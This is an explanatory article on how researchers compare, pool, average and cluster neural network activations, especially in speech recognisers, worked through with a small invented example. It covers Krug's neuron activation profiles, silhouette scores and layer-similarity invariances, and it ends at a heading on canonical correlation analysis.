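# Comparing and projecting neural network activations when the input data cannot be shown as images

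## What activation vectors are and why some data needs them compared

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a recorded word, into an output, such as a label, through a long series of simple calculations, using numbers set by training on examples. The intermediate results are called activations, and anyone with access to the network's inner layers can record them. Researchers compare activations between inputs or between networks to learn how a network works. They do this with all kinds of data, but it matters most for speech, sensor signals and other data where the better-known ways of explaining a network produce a picture that few people can read.

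### Neurons, layers and the activation matrix

A neuron, the network's unit of calculation, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, usually together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. One common function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs come close to the desired ones.

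Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. Krug (2024), in *Neuroscience-Inspired Analysis and Visualization of Deep Neural Networks*, a dissertation that uses speech as its example of data that can't be judged by eye, describes how early layers learn simple patterns and deeper layers combine them into more complex ones. Neurons in the same layer usually aren't connected to one another, so their order carries no meaning, and neuron 2 is no closer to neuron 3 than to neuron 300. Some layers of image networks keep the picture's spatial layout, so a plot of their outputs can still make sense. A plot of the raw outputs of most other layers shows almost nothing useful.

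An activation vector lists the outputs of all neurons in one layer for one input. Stacking the vectors of many inputs, with one row per input and one column per neuron, gives an activation matrix. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, write this matrix as R, with N rows and D columns. If a layer arranges its outputs in a grid, researchers flatten the grid into one long row. Activations are easy to record by running the inputs through the network and storing each layer's outputs, but the matrices get large. Krug cut the recordings in TIMIT, a collection of English sentences read by 630 speakers, into about 330,000 short pieces, and each piece adds a row to the matrix of every layer studied.

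An invented layer with three neurons keeps the arithmetic small enough to follow by hand. Four speech sounds produce these activations:

| Sound | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| e | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| t | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| p | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The activation vector of the vowel "a" is (4, 1, 0). Neuron 1 is active only for the two vowels, neuron 3 is active only for the two consonants, and neuron 2's activation differs by 1 within each pair.

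### Explanations that lead back to the input

The best-known methods for explaining image networks show what happens inside the network as an image. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) presented two of these methods.

A saliency map starts from one photograph and one output, such as the score for "plane". For every pixel, the researcher computes the gradient of that score, the rate at which the score would change if the pixel changed slightly. A heat map drawn over the photograph shows large gradients as bright areas, marking the pixels to which the score is most sensitive. In one of Krug's examples, the bright area falls mostly on the aircraft. Anyone who knows what an aircraft looks like can judge whether that makes sense.

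Researchers can create an image of what a neuron responds to without using a photograph, by optimising the input. They freeze the network's weights, pick a neuron and change the input values step by step to increase its activation. *A Survey of Deep Learning for Scientific Discovery* (Raghu and Schmidt, 2020) reproduces an example for a neuron that turned out to detect soccer balls, tennis balls, baseballs and even the legs of soccer players.

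Both techniques have weaknesses on images too. *Analyzing and Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition* (2021), later included in Krug's dissertation, cites an experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, who replaced layer weights with random values and found that some kinds of saliency map barely changed. Such maps can therefore reveal little about the effects of training. Optimised images tend to look like noise unless the researcher adds constraints that push them towards natural pictures. Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability*, argues that these constraints are themselves an interpretation, made before anyone looks at the result.

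A person can look at a saliency map of a photograph and recognise something, but with speech this often fails. Speech networks commonly receive a spectrogram, a chart with time along one axis, frequency along the other, and colour for the strength of each frequency at each moment. The spectrogram pieces that Krug used have 206 time steps and 128 frequency bands, so a saliency map for one of them scores 26,368 values. Experts can read spectrograms, but laypersons find them hard, as *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features* (2023) points out. *Why Do You Say It Like That?* (2026), a paper on detecting fake speech, distinguishes where a model is sensitive from what linguistic evidence supports its prediction. Even an expert can't tell from the map alone whether a highlighted patch reflects a particular vowel or just the length or pitch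 of the segment.

Sensor signals are even harder to interpret by eye. *Time series saliency maps* (2025) describes a network that infers heart rate from an optical pulse sensor. Every time point in that signal mixes the heartbeat with interference, so a map of the important time points does not show which of the two the network used. The paper's map for a seizure detector also did not make the seizure-related oscillations easy to see.

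Optimised inputs have a similar problem. According to the 2021 article, those made for speech networks often neither sound like speech nor look like spectrograms of it. Constraints can make them more like real recordings, but they may then no longer represent what the neuron learned.

This complaint applies less to text, because a person can read a highlighted word, and Krug counts text among the data that suit explanations by input feature. Long texts are harder because they have thousands of words, each with its own score, and a reader cannot take them all in at a glance.

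Input-directed methods do sometimes work for sound. *AudioMNIST* (2018) used relevance maps on spectrograms of spoken digits to show that a network classifying the speaker's gender relied mainly on differences in the lower frequencies. According to *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026), the same project also proposed playing the relevant parts of a recording aloud instead of drawing them. *Beyond saliency* (2025) links the highlighted regions in emotional speech to acoustic cues that experts already use.

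In each of these successes, either the answer was simple or people could rely on something other than an untrained eye. But hardly anyone would understand a brain recording better by listening to it. Displaying the input better also does not reveal what a network's hidden neurons encode. According to *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification*, most explanations of audio networks work at the level of the input and leave this out.

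### The argument from relative likeness

Krug's dissertation starts from people's ability to judge similarity in data they cannot read. Almost anyone can tell that a spoken "a" is closer to "e" than to "t", even though hardly anyone can describe it as a spectrogram. A researcher can therefore record a layer's activations for all three sounds and check whether those for "a" and "e" are closer together than those for "a" and "t". Similarly, the activations for pictures of a cat and a lion should be closer to each other than to those for an elephant. The test does not require anyone to specify which features define a cat or to map activations back to the input.

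A single recording of "a" also reflects the speaker's voice and way of speaking, so Krug averages activations over many recordings to get what are called neuron activation profiles. *Measuring Robustness of Speech Recognition from MEG Signals Under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes a related comparison using magnetic recordings of the brain, which are further from everyday experience. It groups speech sounds by the Euclidean distance between the saliency patterns they produce in a network that reads these recordings.

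Krug takes agreement with human expectation as an indication that the network has learned meaningful concepts, and disagreement as a reason to doubt that a speech recogniser works from acoustic ones. Neither conclusion necessarily follows. The sounds "a" and "e" already resemble each other before they reach the network, so a layer that had learned very little might still give them similar activations. Agreement is stronger evidence when similarity in the raw data does not match similarity in meaning.

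Results that disagree with expectations are also hard to interpret. In a network that Krug trained to transcribe speech into letters, the activations for "r" in one middle layer were most similar to those for "a", "o" and "u", which Krug had not expected. When Krug sorted the same layer's activations by speech sound instead of by letter, recognisable families appeared, including one of nasal sounds. The unexpected result for "r" could come from a flaw in the network, from the loose fit between English letters and sounds, or from a wrong expectation. There is no benchmark of known, true similarities to check against, and Krug concedes that the approach gives insight into a network but doesn't explicitly explain its behaviour.

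### Distance and angle

To say that two activation vectors are "close" requires a measure, and two are in common use. Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between them. For vectors x and y with D entries each:

d(x, y) = √[(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (x_D − y_D)²]

The activations for a and e differ only in neuron 2, by 1, so the distance is 1. The activations for a and t differ by 4 in both neuron 1 and neuron 3, so the distance is √(16 + 16) = √32, or about 5.66.

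Cosine similarity ignores the lengths of the vectors and compares their directions:

cos(x, y) = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + x_D y_D) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

‖x‖ is the length of x, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at a right angle and −1 for opposite vectors. After a ReLU no activation is negative, so the cosine lies between 0 and 1. The cosine of a and e is 18 / (√17 × √20), about 0.98, and the cosine of a and t is 1/17, about 0.06. Krug uses the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine, so that similar vectors get small values under both measures.

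| Pair | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| a–e | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| t–p | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| a–t | 5.66 | 0.06 |
| e–p | 5.66 | 0.20 |
| a–p | 5.74 | 0.11 |
| e–t | 5.74 | 0.11 |

Both measures group the vowels together and the consonants together, but the consonant nearest to "a" is t by Euclidean distance and p by cosine. The measures differ more when the overall strength of the activations changes. Suppose a second recording of "a" doubled every activation, to (8, 2, 0). Its Euclidean distance from the original would be 4.12, about four times the distance from "a" to "e", while the cosine would be exactly 1. Which measure is right depends on whether the strength of a response should count as a difference, which can't be determined from the activations alone.

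### Two kinds of comparison

The question so far has been which inputs produce similar activation vectors in one layer. A researcher can answer it by comparing the rows of a single activation matrix.

A separate question is whether two layers, or two networks, arrange the same inputs in the same way. Answering it requires two matrices whose rows stand for the same inputs in the same order. Comparing the rows directly doesn't work. The layers may have different numbers of neurons, so that one row can't be subtracted from the other, and even when the numbers match, the order of neurons is arbitrary. If a second network has the toy layer's neurons 1 and 3 swapped, its vector for a is (0, 1, 4), which is 5.66 away from the original vector for a and identical to the original vector for t. But the distances between sounds within the second network are unchanged, so a and e are still 1 apart, and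 a and t are still 5.66 apart. A useful score has to show that the two layers arrange the four sounds identically.

### Activations and decisions

Here, a network's decision means the output that later layers compute from these activations. For a classifier, Klabunde and colleagues describe the output as one score per class, with the highest score giving the predicted class. Later layers may use some of a middle layer's activations and ignore the rest.

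If a later neuron in the toy network subtracts 1.5 from the activation of neuron 2 and applies a ReLU, its output is 0.5 for e and 0 for a. It therefore separates two sounds that are nearly the same by both measures. It also outputs 0 for t, although a and t lie far apart. The neuron's output does not depend on the most visible pattern in the layer, the separation of vowels from consonants. Similarly, Krug cautions that a network whose activations differ between people of different skin colour does not necessarily discriminate between them in its output.

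A pattern in activations therefore shows what information later layers could use, but finding out which information they use requires changing the activations. For the sound a, setting neuron 1 to zero moves the activation vector by a distance of 4 and leaves the later neuron's output at 0. Raising neuron 2 from 1 to 2 moves the vector by a distance of only 1 but switches the later neuron on.

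## Averaging and clustering activations for groups of inputs

The four sounds in the toy layer produced one activation vector each, but real inputs rarely do. A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each of its layers outputs one vector per token. A speech network outputs a vector for every time step of a recording. A text of 20 tokens and a text of 300 therefore produce different numbers of vectors, so researchers cannot simply subtract one set from the other. Even when two recordings have the same length, the same sound may come early in one and late in the other. Before comparing inputs, researchers have to pool the vectors, cut the inputs to one length or shift them so that matching moments line up, and each of these steps discards some information.

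### Pooling the tokens of a text

*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes three common ways to turn a text's vectors into one. Last-token pooling keeps only the vector of the final token. Mean pooling averages each neuron over all tokens, and max pooling keeps each neuron's highest value. If the toy layer receives the two sounds of "at" one after the other, and then those of "ta", the rules give:

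| Rule | "at" | "ta" |
|---|---|---|
| Last | (0, 1, 4) | (4, 1, 0) |
| Mean | (2, 1, 2) | (2, 1, 2) |
| Maximum | (4, 1, 4) | (4, 1, 4) |

The mean and the maximum do not depend on the order of the sounds, so they are the same for "at" and "ta". The last vector differs between these two, but it would be the same for "at" and "et".

Real language models lose less than this. In a model that writes from left to right, the activations at each token can carry information from all earlier tokens, so the last vector may summarise the whole text. But such a model is trained to predict the next token, and the last vector is also used for that prediction. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) looked for the faulty step in records of AI agents that had failed. On one set of records, using the mean over a step's tokens identified the faulty step in 40.3% of cases, compared with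 24.8% using the last token. The paper attributes this gap to the last token mostly reflecting what comes next. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) also got better results from the mean, and warns that the last token may be just a punctuation mark.

*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026), a broader comparison, found a smaller gap. It tested 18 distinct pooling rules on three language models, using 37,693 passages and 17 concepts such as academic tone and toxicity. For each rule, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the pooled vectors) had to separate passages with a concept from passages without it. The score is the probability that the probe ranks a random passage with the concept above a random one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The best rule averaged 0.780 and the last token 0.764. Six concepts were so easy that every rule scored above 0.90, which hides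 part of the difference. On concepts of medium difficulty, the gap was between 0.042 and 0.113. The last-token score also varied about three times as much from model to model.

No pooling rule works best in every case. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that mean pooling improved sentiment detection by only 0.006 to 0.015, which was not statistically significant. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, the last token worked best for environmental content, and the maximum worked best for social and governance content. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) got similar results from the mean and the maximum, but found the last token unstable in some models. Researchers also have to choose which tokens to pool. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) normally uses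 only the tokens the model generates, not the prompt.

Most of these tests measure how easily a classifier can predict a property from the pooled vectors. The distances between the vectors can change a lot without changing that score, so anyone comparing distances should check whether the result holds under a different pooling rule.

### Frames and utterances in speech

Speech researchers choose between the frame, a slice of a few milliseconds, and the whole utterance. A frame preserves timing, but the researcher has to know which sound it belongs to. TIMIT includes labels for phonemes, the distinct speech sounds of a language. For other recordings, researchers can use forced alignment, in which software matches a known transcript to the audio.

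*Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses frames labelled by forced alignment. It counts a neuron as active in a frame if its activation is in the top 1% of its layer. For each phoneme, it then lists the neurons that are active in more than 1% of that phoneme's frames. This gives each phoneme a row of ones and zeros, which does not show how strongly each neuron responds.

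Averaging activations over the whole utterance requires no frame labels, but it mixes all the sounds together. In *Analyzing analytical methods*, Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020) analyzed both single frames and activations pooled over the utterance in three speech networks. They compared each trained network with an untrained version that had random weights, because an analysis that detects learning should give the two different scores. The scores differed clearly for pooled activations but not always for single frames. Chrupała and colleagues recommend adding a pooled analysis to any analysis of frames.

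### Neuron activation profiles

Krug's neuron activation profiles are averages over many recordings of the activations around each sound. Each profile covers a stretch of time longer than a single frame but shorter than the whole utterance. The idea comes from the event-related potential, a standard technique in brain research. Neuroscientists present the same stimulus many times, record the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, line up the recordings at the moment of the stimulus and average them, which cancels out activity unrelated to the stimulus. An artificial network has no such noise because it responds identically each time it receives the same input. Averaging its activations instead removes the differences between speakers and pronunciations.

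The networks are convolutional, so each layer slides a set of small filters along the recording. Each filter produces one activation per time step. Below, "neuron" means one of these filters.

The responses have to be aligned in time before they are averaged. Suppose a neuron responds to "t" with activations of (0, 4, 0, 0, 0) over five time steps in one recording and (0, 0, 0, 4, 0) in another. The average is (0, 2, 0, 2, 0), which shows two weak responses even though each recording had a single strong one. Shifting both responses to the middle time step before averaging gives (0, 0, 4, 0, 0).

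*Neuron Activation Profiles for Interpreting Convolutional Speech Recognition Models* (Krug, 2018) presented the first version, which did not use this shift. Krug averaged the activations of each group and then sorted each neuron's averaged values by size, which made the profiles independent of time. In the example, sorting turns the blurred average into (2, 2, 0, 0, 0). Sorting makes the profiles of different groups comparable, but it discards the order of the values in time, and it cannot undo the blurring because the values have already been averaged.

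Krug and Stober (2020), in *Gradient-Adjusted Neuron Activation Profiles for Comprehensive Introspection of Convolutional Speech Recognition Models*, replaced the sorting with an alignment based on saliency. Saliency here is the same kind of gradient as in a saliency map, but for an activation instead of a pixel. The 2021 article *Analyzing and Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition* refined the method and named the results saliency-adjusted neuron activation profiles, or SNAPs. The procedure has six steps:

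1. Cut the spectrogram into pieces as long as the stretch of input that the network uses for one output. Run each piece through the network and find the letter or phoneme with the highest score at the central time step.
2. In every layer, record the activations and compute the saliency of each one for that highest score.
3. Find the time step at which |saliency| × activation is largest. Shift the activations until that step is in the centre, cropping one side and filling the other with zeros, and shift the saliency values in the same way.
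4. Average the shifted activations over all pieces in a group, such as all those that the network transcribed as "t".
5. Subtract the average over the whole data set, so that the profile shows how the group differs from the usual response.
6. Average the size of the saliency values over the group, scale the result to run from 0 to 1, and multiply the profile by it. Activations with little influence on the output shrink towards zero.

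Step 3 uses the product because, as Krug and Stober point out, an output can be very sensitive to an inactive neuron. The 2021 version also smooths the saliency values slightly before this step so that a single outlier gradient does not determine the alignment.

The toy layer has no time steps, but it can illustrate steps 5 and 6 if we treat each vector as the average of a group. The mean of the four sounds is (2, 1.5, 2). We compute the saliency for the later neuron from the previous section, which subtracts 1.5 from the activation of neuron 2. Before the ReLU, its gradient is 1 for neuron 2 and 0 for neurons 1 and 3, so the mask is (0, 1, 0) for every sound.

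| Sound | Activations | Minus the mean | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (4, 1, 0) | (2, −0.5, −2) | (0, −0.5, 0) |
| e | (4, 2, 0) | (2, 0.5, −2) | (0, 0.5, 0) |
| t | (0, 1, 4) | (−2, −0.5, 2) | (0, −0.5, 0) |
| p | (0, 2, 4) | (−2, 0.5, 2) | (0, 0.5, 0) |

Subtracting the mean leaves all Euclidean distances unchanged, but it changes the angles. The cosine similarity of "a" and "t" falls from 0.06 to −0.94. Krug counts this as an advantage, because the groups become easier to tell apart. The cost is that the cosine of two sounds now depends on which other groups are in the data. A very common group can also pull the overall mean towards itself, so Krug's dissertation by default subtracts the average of the group profiles, in which every group has equal weight. (Krug also equates the cosine distance after this step with correlation distance. That is not right in general, since correlation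 centres each vector on the mean of its own entries, not each neuron on its mean over the inputs.)

Masking has a much larger effect. The profiles of "a" and "t" were 5.66 apart and are now identical, while "a" and "e" still differ by 1. Comparing masked profiles shows how similar groups are in what matters to one output, which can be quite different from their similarity in the layer as a whole. Krug and Stober found smaller differences between the clusterings of letters and of phonemes in 2020 than in the 2018 work, and they think masking is the most likely reason.

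Profiles for the last layer should use the network's final scores before they are converted into probabilities. Speech recognisers usually make this conversion, and a confident network gives nearly all the probability to one class. Every group's profile then has a single large entry, and all pairs of groups are about equally far apart. This happened in the 2018 work, so the later versions use the unconverted scores.

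### Testing the alignment

Saliency-based alignment works only if the output depends most on the moment when the sound occurs. TIMIT's labels make it possible to check this directly. For the 2021 article, Krug and colleagues trained two networks, with 6 and 12 layers, to transcribe speech into phonemes. They then looked up which phoneme the speaker was producing at the centre of each piece.

| | Shallow network | Deep network |
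|---|---|---|
| Predicted phoneme at the centre, before alignment | 3.7% | 3.6% |
| The same, after alignment | 59.3% | 38.8% |
| Predicted phoneme within 16 ms of the centre, after alignment | 80.3% | 58.6% |
| Average error after alignment | 26 ms | 37 ms |

No method could have reached 100%, because in 6.4% of the pieces the speaker never produced the predicted phoneme. Averaging also tolerates some error, since being off by 16 ms blurs a profile only slightly and a minority of badly placed pieces has little effect on the mean. The alignment is therefore accurate enough for averaging in the shallow network. In the deep network, most pieces are aligned correctly only if small errors count as correct.

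Krug blames overfitting, where a network memorises its training examples instead of learning features that also work on new ones, but the evidence for this is thin. The deep network made fewer errors per training sentence than the shallow one, 0.15 against 0.59. Both did far worse on new sentences, where the deep network made 15.8 errors per sentence and the shallow one 15.1, a difference of only about 4%. Six of the seven phonemes with the largest errors were closures, the moments when the mouth shuts before a sound such as "p". Krug looked at where the alignment landed and did not find the pattern expected if the deep network recognised a closure by the sound that always follows it. It is still unclear why the deep network's alignments miss so often.

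With images, anyone can check the result by eye. Krug placed handwritten digits at random positions in larger empty images, trained a network on them and averaged the images of each digit. The plain averages were unrecognisable, but after aligning the images before averaging, many digits were recognisable. The 7 came out as a mixture because the alignment point was sometimes the foot of the long stroke and sometimes the corner at the top. The 9 stayed unrecognisable. Krug suspects that the network labels anything that does not look like another digit as "9", and so has no feature of the 9 to align on.

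A blurred profile can come from poor alignment, a group whose members have little in common, or a network that uses several different cues. Krug recommends using data that are already aligned or aligning them by their known features, and aligning them by saliency only when neither is possible.

### Distance matrices, clusters and the silhouette score

Once every group has a profile, a distance matrix lists the distances between all pairs. For the unmasked toy profiles it is:

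| | a | e | t | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1.00 | 5.66 | 5.74 |
| e | 1.00 | 0 | 5.74 | 5.66 |
| t | 5.66 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.00 |
| p | 5.74 | 5.66 | 1.00 | 0 |

The distances between four groups are easy to read directly, but 60 phonemes have almost 1,800 pairwise distances. Hierarchical clustering organizes the phonemes by similarity. It starts with every group in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until only one is left. Krug uses complete linkage, in which the distance between two clusters is the largest distance between any of their members. In the toy layer, "a" and "e" merge at a distance of 1, as do "t" and "p", and the two pairs merge at 5.74. A dendrogram, or tree diagram, shows the sequence of mergers.

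To get separate clusters, the researcher cuts the tree at a chosen distance. Any threshold between 1 and 5.74 gives two clusters, the vowels and the plosive consonants "t" and "p". A lower threshold leaves the four sounds separate, and a higher one puts them all in one cluster. The choice hardly matters in the toy layer because the gap between these distances is so wide, but most real layers don't have such a wide gap.

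The silhouette score measures how well a given set of clusters fits the distances. For each point, let d_own be its average distance to the other members of its cluster, and d_other its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Then:

s = (d_other − d_own) / max(d_own, d_other)

For "a", d_own is 1.00 and d_other is (5.66 + 5.74) / 2 = 5.70, so s = 4.70 / 5.70, or 0.825. The other three sounds have the same value by symmetry, and the score for vowels against plosives is their average, 0.825. Putting "a" with "t" and "e" with "p" would score −0.40, because each sound would be closer to the other cluster than to its own.

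### A layer that should encode phonemes

A silhouette score is informative about a network only if it is higher where the network separates the groups. Krug and colleagues tested this by building networks in which they knew where to expect phonemes. They took the first five layers of the shallow phoneme network, added seven new layers on top, and trained the new layers to produce letters while keeping the first five fixed. For a second network, they then trained all the layers further. A third network of the same size learned letters from the start. If the score works, phonemes should cluster best at layer 5 in the first two networks, and better there than in the third.

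Averaged over four thresholds, the score at layer 5 was 0.15 for the network with fixed layers, 0.16 for the one with further training and 0.09 for the ordinary one. The scores differ in the expected direction, but all three are low. The largest difference between any two networks was in the output layer, where the ordinary network scored 0.31 and the one with fixed layers scored 0.21. The experiment gave no reason to expect a difference there.

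The result also depends heavily on the threshold. Krug and colleagues set it at the 87th, 90th, 93rd and 96th percentiles of the distances. At the two higher settings, the scores of the networks with phoneme layers rose sharply from layer 4 to layer 5, as expected. At the two lower settings, the ordinary network scored higher. A researcher who had tried only the 87th percentile would have concluded that the test had failed. The article sensibly recommends always using several thresholds, but this does not settle what to conclude when their results differ.

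The score was designed to reward separate clusters, but it was highest where there were hardly any. At the 96th percentile, layer 5 of the network with fixed layers had only one large cluster. The ordinary network had a lower score, yet one cluster at the same layer contained most of the vowels. Krug's plausible explanation is that a layer trained on phonemes keeps each phoneme about equally far from all the others, so no families stand out.

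### When a high score misleads

A high score can be misleading. In layer 5 of the ordinary network, where "r" had unexpected neighbours and only the phonemes formed recognisable families, letters still scored higher than phonemes. Only "j" stood apart, and all the other letters formed one large cluster. The network had predicted "j" for just 160 of about 330,000 pieces, and Krug suspects that this rare letter alone produced the high score.

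A single outlying group can produce a high silhouette score. Suppose the toy layer had a fifth group with the profile (0, 40, 0), and this group formed one cluster while the four sounds formed another. Each sound would be an average of about 4.1 from the others in its cluster and 38 or 39 from the outlier, so it would score about 0.89. A cluster of one counts as 0 by convention, which brings the average to 0.71. This is nearly as high as the score for separating vowels from plosives, even though the new clustering ignores that difference. With 26 letters, the single zero would lower the average even less. Rare groups are likely to become such outliers, because an average over few recordings retains more of their individual peculiarities.

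One large cluster thus counts as a success for phonemes in one network and as an artefact for letters in another. Krug points out that the distances between the letter profiles were much larger. The silhouette score doesn't reflect this because it stays the same when all distances are multiplied by the same number, so researchers have to look at the distances and the clusters themselves.

Krug and Stober had encountered a similar problem in 2020 with a network trained on the larger LibriSpeech collection. The score for phonemes was highest in layer 9, but the clusters there were large and did not match any families of sounds. Clusters that matched families appeared from layer 10 on, where the score dropped. Layers 10 and 11 have many more neurons than the others, which changes how the distances are distributed and probably caused the drop.

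Averages can also mislead before any clustering. English speakers pronounce the letter "a" in several ways, including the vowel of "cat" and the vowel of "father". Both vowels have a strong band of frequencies near 700 Hz, but the second band is near 1,900 Hz for "cat" and near 1,200 Hz for "father". Krug's profile for the letter "a" at the input looks much more like the vowel of "cat", which was the more common pronunciation, and a reader can't tell from the profile that it leaves out the other one. For this reason, Krug computes profiles for single phonemes and advises against broad groups such as "all vowels".

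The 2021 article concludes that clustering quality alone cannot show which layers encode meaningful concepts, but still recommends using the score to choose layers for closer inspection. Even this use is optimistic for the ordinary network, because phonemes scored lowest in layer 5, where Krug then found clear families of nasals, fricatives and plosives.

### Human expectation as a test

If the score can't identify a meaningful layer, a person has to judge whether the clusters make sense. Krug's method depends on this judgement, and it has two weaknesses in practice.

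The first, already noted, is that sensible clusters may owe little to training. Chrupała and colleagues cite earlier findings that much information can be read even from networks with random weights. In one of their three networks, a classifier could identify phonemes from single frames almost as well before training as after it. Running Krug's clustering on an untrained copy of the network and on the spectrograms themselves would show how much of the agreement with human expectation comes from learning. Krug and colleagues did cluster the spectrograms, but they compared only networks that had been trained in different ways.

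The second weakness is that researchers can choose among many clusterings and many ways to interpret them. Twelve layers and four thresholds give 48 clusterings of the same phonemes, and Krug named the families in layer 5 after inspecting the clusters. Phoneticians group sounds in many ways, such as by tongue position, airflow or vocal cord vibration, so some cluster will nearly always match one of these groupings. Writing down a prediction in advance, as Krug and colleagues did when they predicted a peak at layer 5, makes the test much stricter.

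Lin and colleagues provide more evidence of what training contributes by comparing the silhouette scores of a speech network before and after further training on two tasks. Training it to identify speakers made the clusters for gender and pitch much tighter, as one would expect if the clusters reflect what the network has learned. Training it to recognise phonemes hardly changed the phoneme clusters, perhaps because the network already separated phonemes well.

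In the network trained to identify speakers, they also found the neurons that respond specifically to female voices and erased their contribution to the next layer. This raised the error rate by 18.6 percentage points for women and 4.1 for men. Erasing the neurons for male voices raised it by 22.4 points for men and 2.2 for women. A result like this makes agreement with expectation much more convincing, because it shows that the network uses the difference between the groups and doesn't merely contain it.

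### Clusters of speakers

Lin and colleagues calculated their silhouette scores after reducing the activation patterns to a few dimensions, so the scores describe the reduced data rather than the layer itself. Xu, Wang and Plumbley (2026), in *Explainable AI in Speaker Recognition*, warn that a cluster seen after such a reduction may not exist in the original space. They therefore cluster the full activation vectors and use a drawing only to display the finished tree.

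Xu and colleagues' network recognises people by their voices. They clustered the activation vectors from its second-to-last layer for recordings of 40 speakers of 12 nationalities, without first averaging the vectors into groups. They used single linkage, in which the distance between two clusters is the distance between their closest members, and a related method that requires clusters to be dense. To interpret the resulting tree of clusters, they searched it for the cluster that best matches each speaker, gender, nationality, and combination of gender and nationality.

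Xu and colleagues score the match between a cluster and a class by two proportions. Precision is the share of the cluster that belongs to the class, and recall is the share of the class that the cluster contains. Researchers often combine the two into the F-score, a kind of average, but Xu and colleagues prefer to report the smaller one because it shows what is wrong with the match. For example, the best cluster for British men had a precision of 0.59, so 41% of its recordings came from other people. The best cluster for British women had a recall of 0.52, so it missed almost half of their recordings.

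Single linkage on four-second clips gave the best results. The overall match was close to 1 for individual speakers and for gender, and above 0.6 for nationality. The tree first splits into a male cluster with a precision of 98% and a female cluster with 99%, and most combinations of gender and nationality appear further down. Shorter clips gave worse clusters, and the network was also much worse at telling speakers apart on the shortest clips. Its error rate was 22% on 0.2-second clips and about 2% on four-second clips.

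The match for speakers is expected, because the network was trained to tell them apart. The split by gender is more interesting, though male and female voices differ so much in pitch that a simpler analysis of the audio might find it too. The findings on nationality are the weakest. The 40 speakers are spread over 24 combinations of gender and nationality, which is fewer than two speakers per combination on average. The cluster for Irish men matches its class perfectly, but if the recordings contain only one or two Irish men, the cluster may reflect their individual voices rather than their nationality. Xu and colleagues suggest that the clusters for Irish, British and Canadian men are neighbours because of historical and linguistic ties between the countries, but a few similar voices could produce the same tree. The search also picks the best of thousands of clusters for every class, which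 raises the scores even of classes that the network does not represent. Randomly reassigning nationalities among speakers of the same gender and repeating the search would show how high a match can get by chance.

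## Scores that compare two layers or two networks

Clustering shows how one layer arranges its inputs. To check whether another layer arranges them the same way, a researcher calculates a single score from the two layers' activation matrices, R and R′. The layers can belong to one network, to two copies of a network trained from different random starting weights, or to networks with different designs.

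### Why neurons cannot be matched one by one

The toy layer with neurons 1 and 3 swapped showed the simplest obstacle to comparison, which is that the order of neurons is arbitrary. Two networks that learn the same task also often mix the same information differently across their neurons, so that one neuron in the first network corresponds to a weighted sum of several neurons in the second. Pairing each neuron with its closest counterpart in the other network would correct for a different order, but it usually fails because of this mixing.

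In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) trained a small network twice on the same task, from different random weights. The two copies' most active neurons responded quite differently to the inputs, but suitably chosen weighted sums of their neurons were nearly identical, apart from their sign. In an image network, keeping 20 such sums preserved more accuracy than keeping 100 neurons chosen to match them, so each sum must draw on several neurons. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) cite evidence that reordering neurons is not enough to turn one network's activations into another's. In their own experiments, adding one layer of weighted sums was usually enough for the second network to continue from the first network's activations.

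### What a score can ignore

A score therefore has to ignore some differences between activation matrices. It is invariant to a transformation if applying that transformation to either matrix leaves the score unchanged. The score then cannot detect differences produced by that transformation.

| Transformation | What it preserves | What an invariant score cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation: reordering the neurons | All distances and angles between inputs | Which neuron carries a property |
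| Rotation or reflection: R becomes RQ, with QᵀQ = I | All distances and angles between inputs | Whether one neuron carries a property or many share it |
| Uniform scaling: every activation times the same positive number | Angles and the ratios of distances | How strong the activations are overall |
| Any invertible linear map: R becomes RA, where A has an inverse | What weighted sums of neurons can recover | Distances and angles |

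A rotation can greatly change the activations of individual neurons while keeping all distances between the sounds the same. Rotating the toy layer's neurons 1 and 3 by 45 degrees gives one neuron with an activation of 2.83 for vowels and −2.83 for consonants, and another with 2.83 for every sound. The first neuron now carries the whole difference between vowels and consonants, which the two neurons shared before. Klabunde and colleagues warn against ignoring rotation when single neurons have their own meaning, as in word representations where one axis runs from "bright" to "dark".

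Adding a constant to a neuron's activations also leaves most scores unchanged, because researchers first centre the matrices by subtracting each neuron's mean over the inputs. All the formulas below are for centred matrices.

Permutations are a special case of rotations and reflections, which are a special case of invertible linear maps. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) points out that a score that ignores both rotation and the scale of individual neurons also ignores every invertible linear map, because any such map can be broken down into a rotation, a separate rescaling of each axis and another rotation. A score that ignores rotation must therefore either count the relative scale of neurons or ignore distances between activations.

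### Canonical correlation analysis

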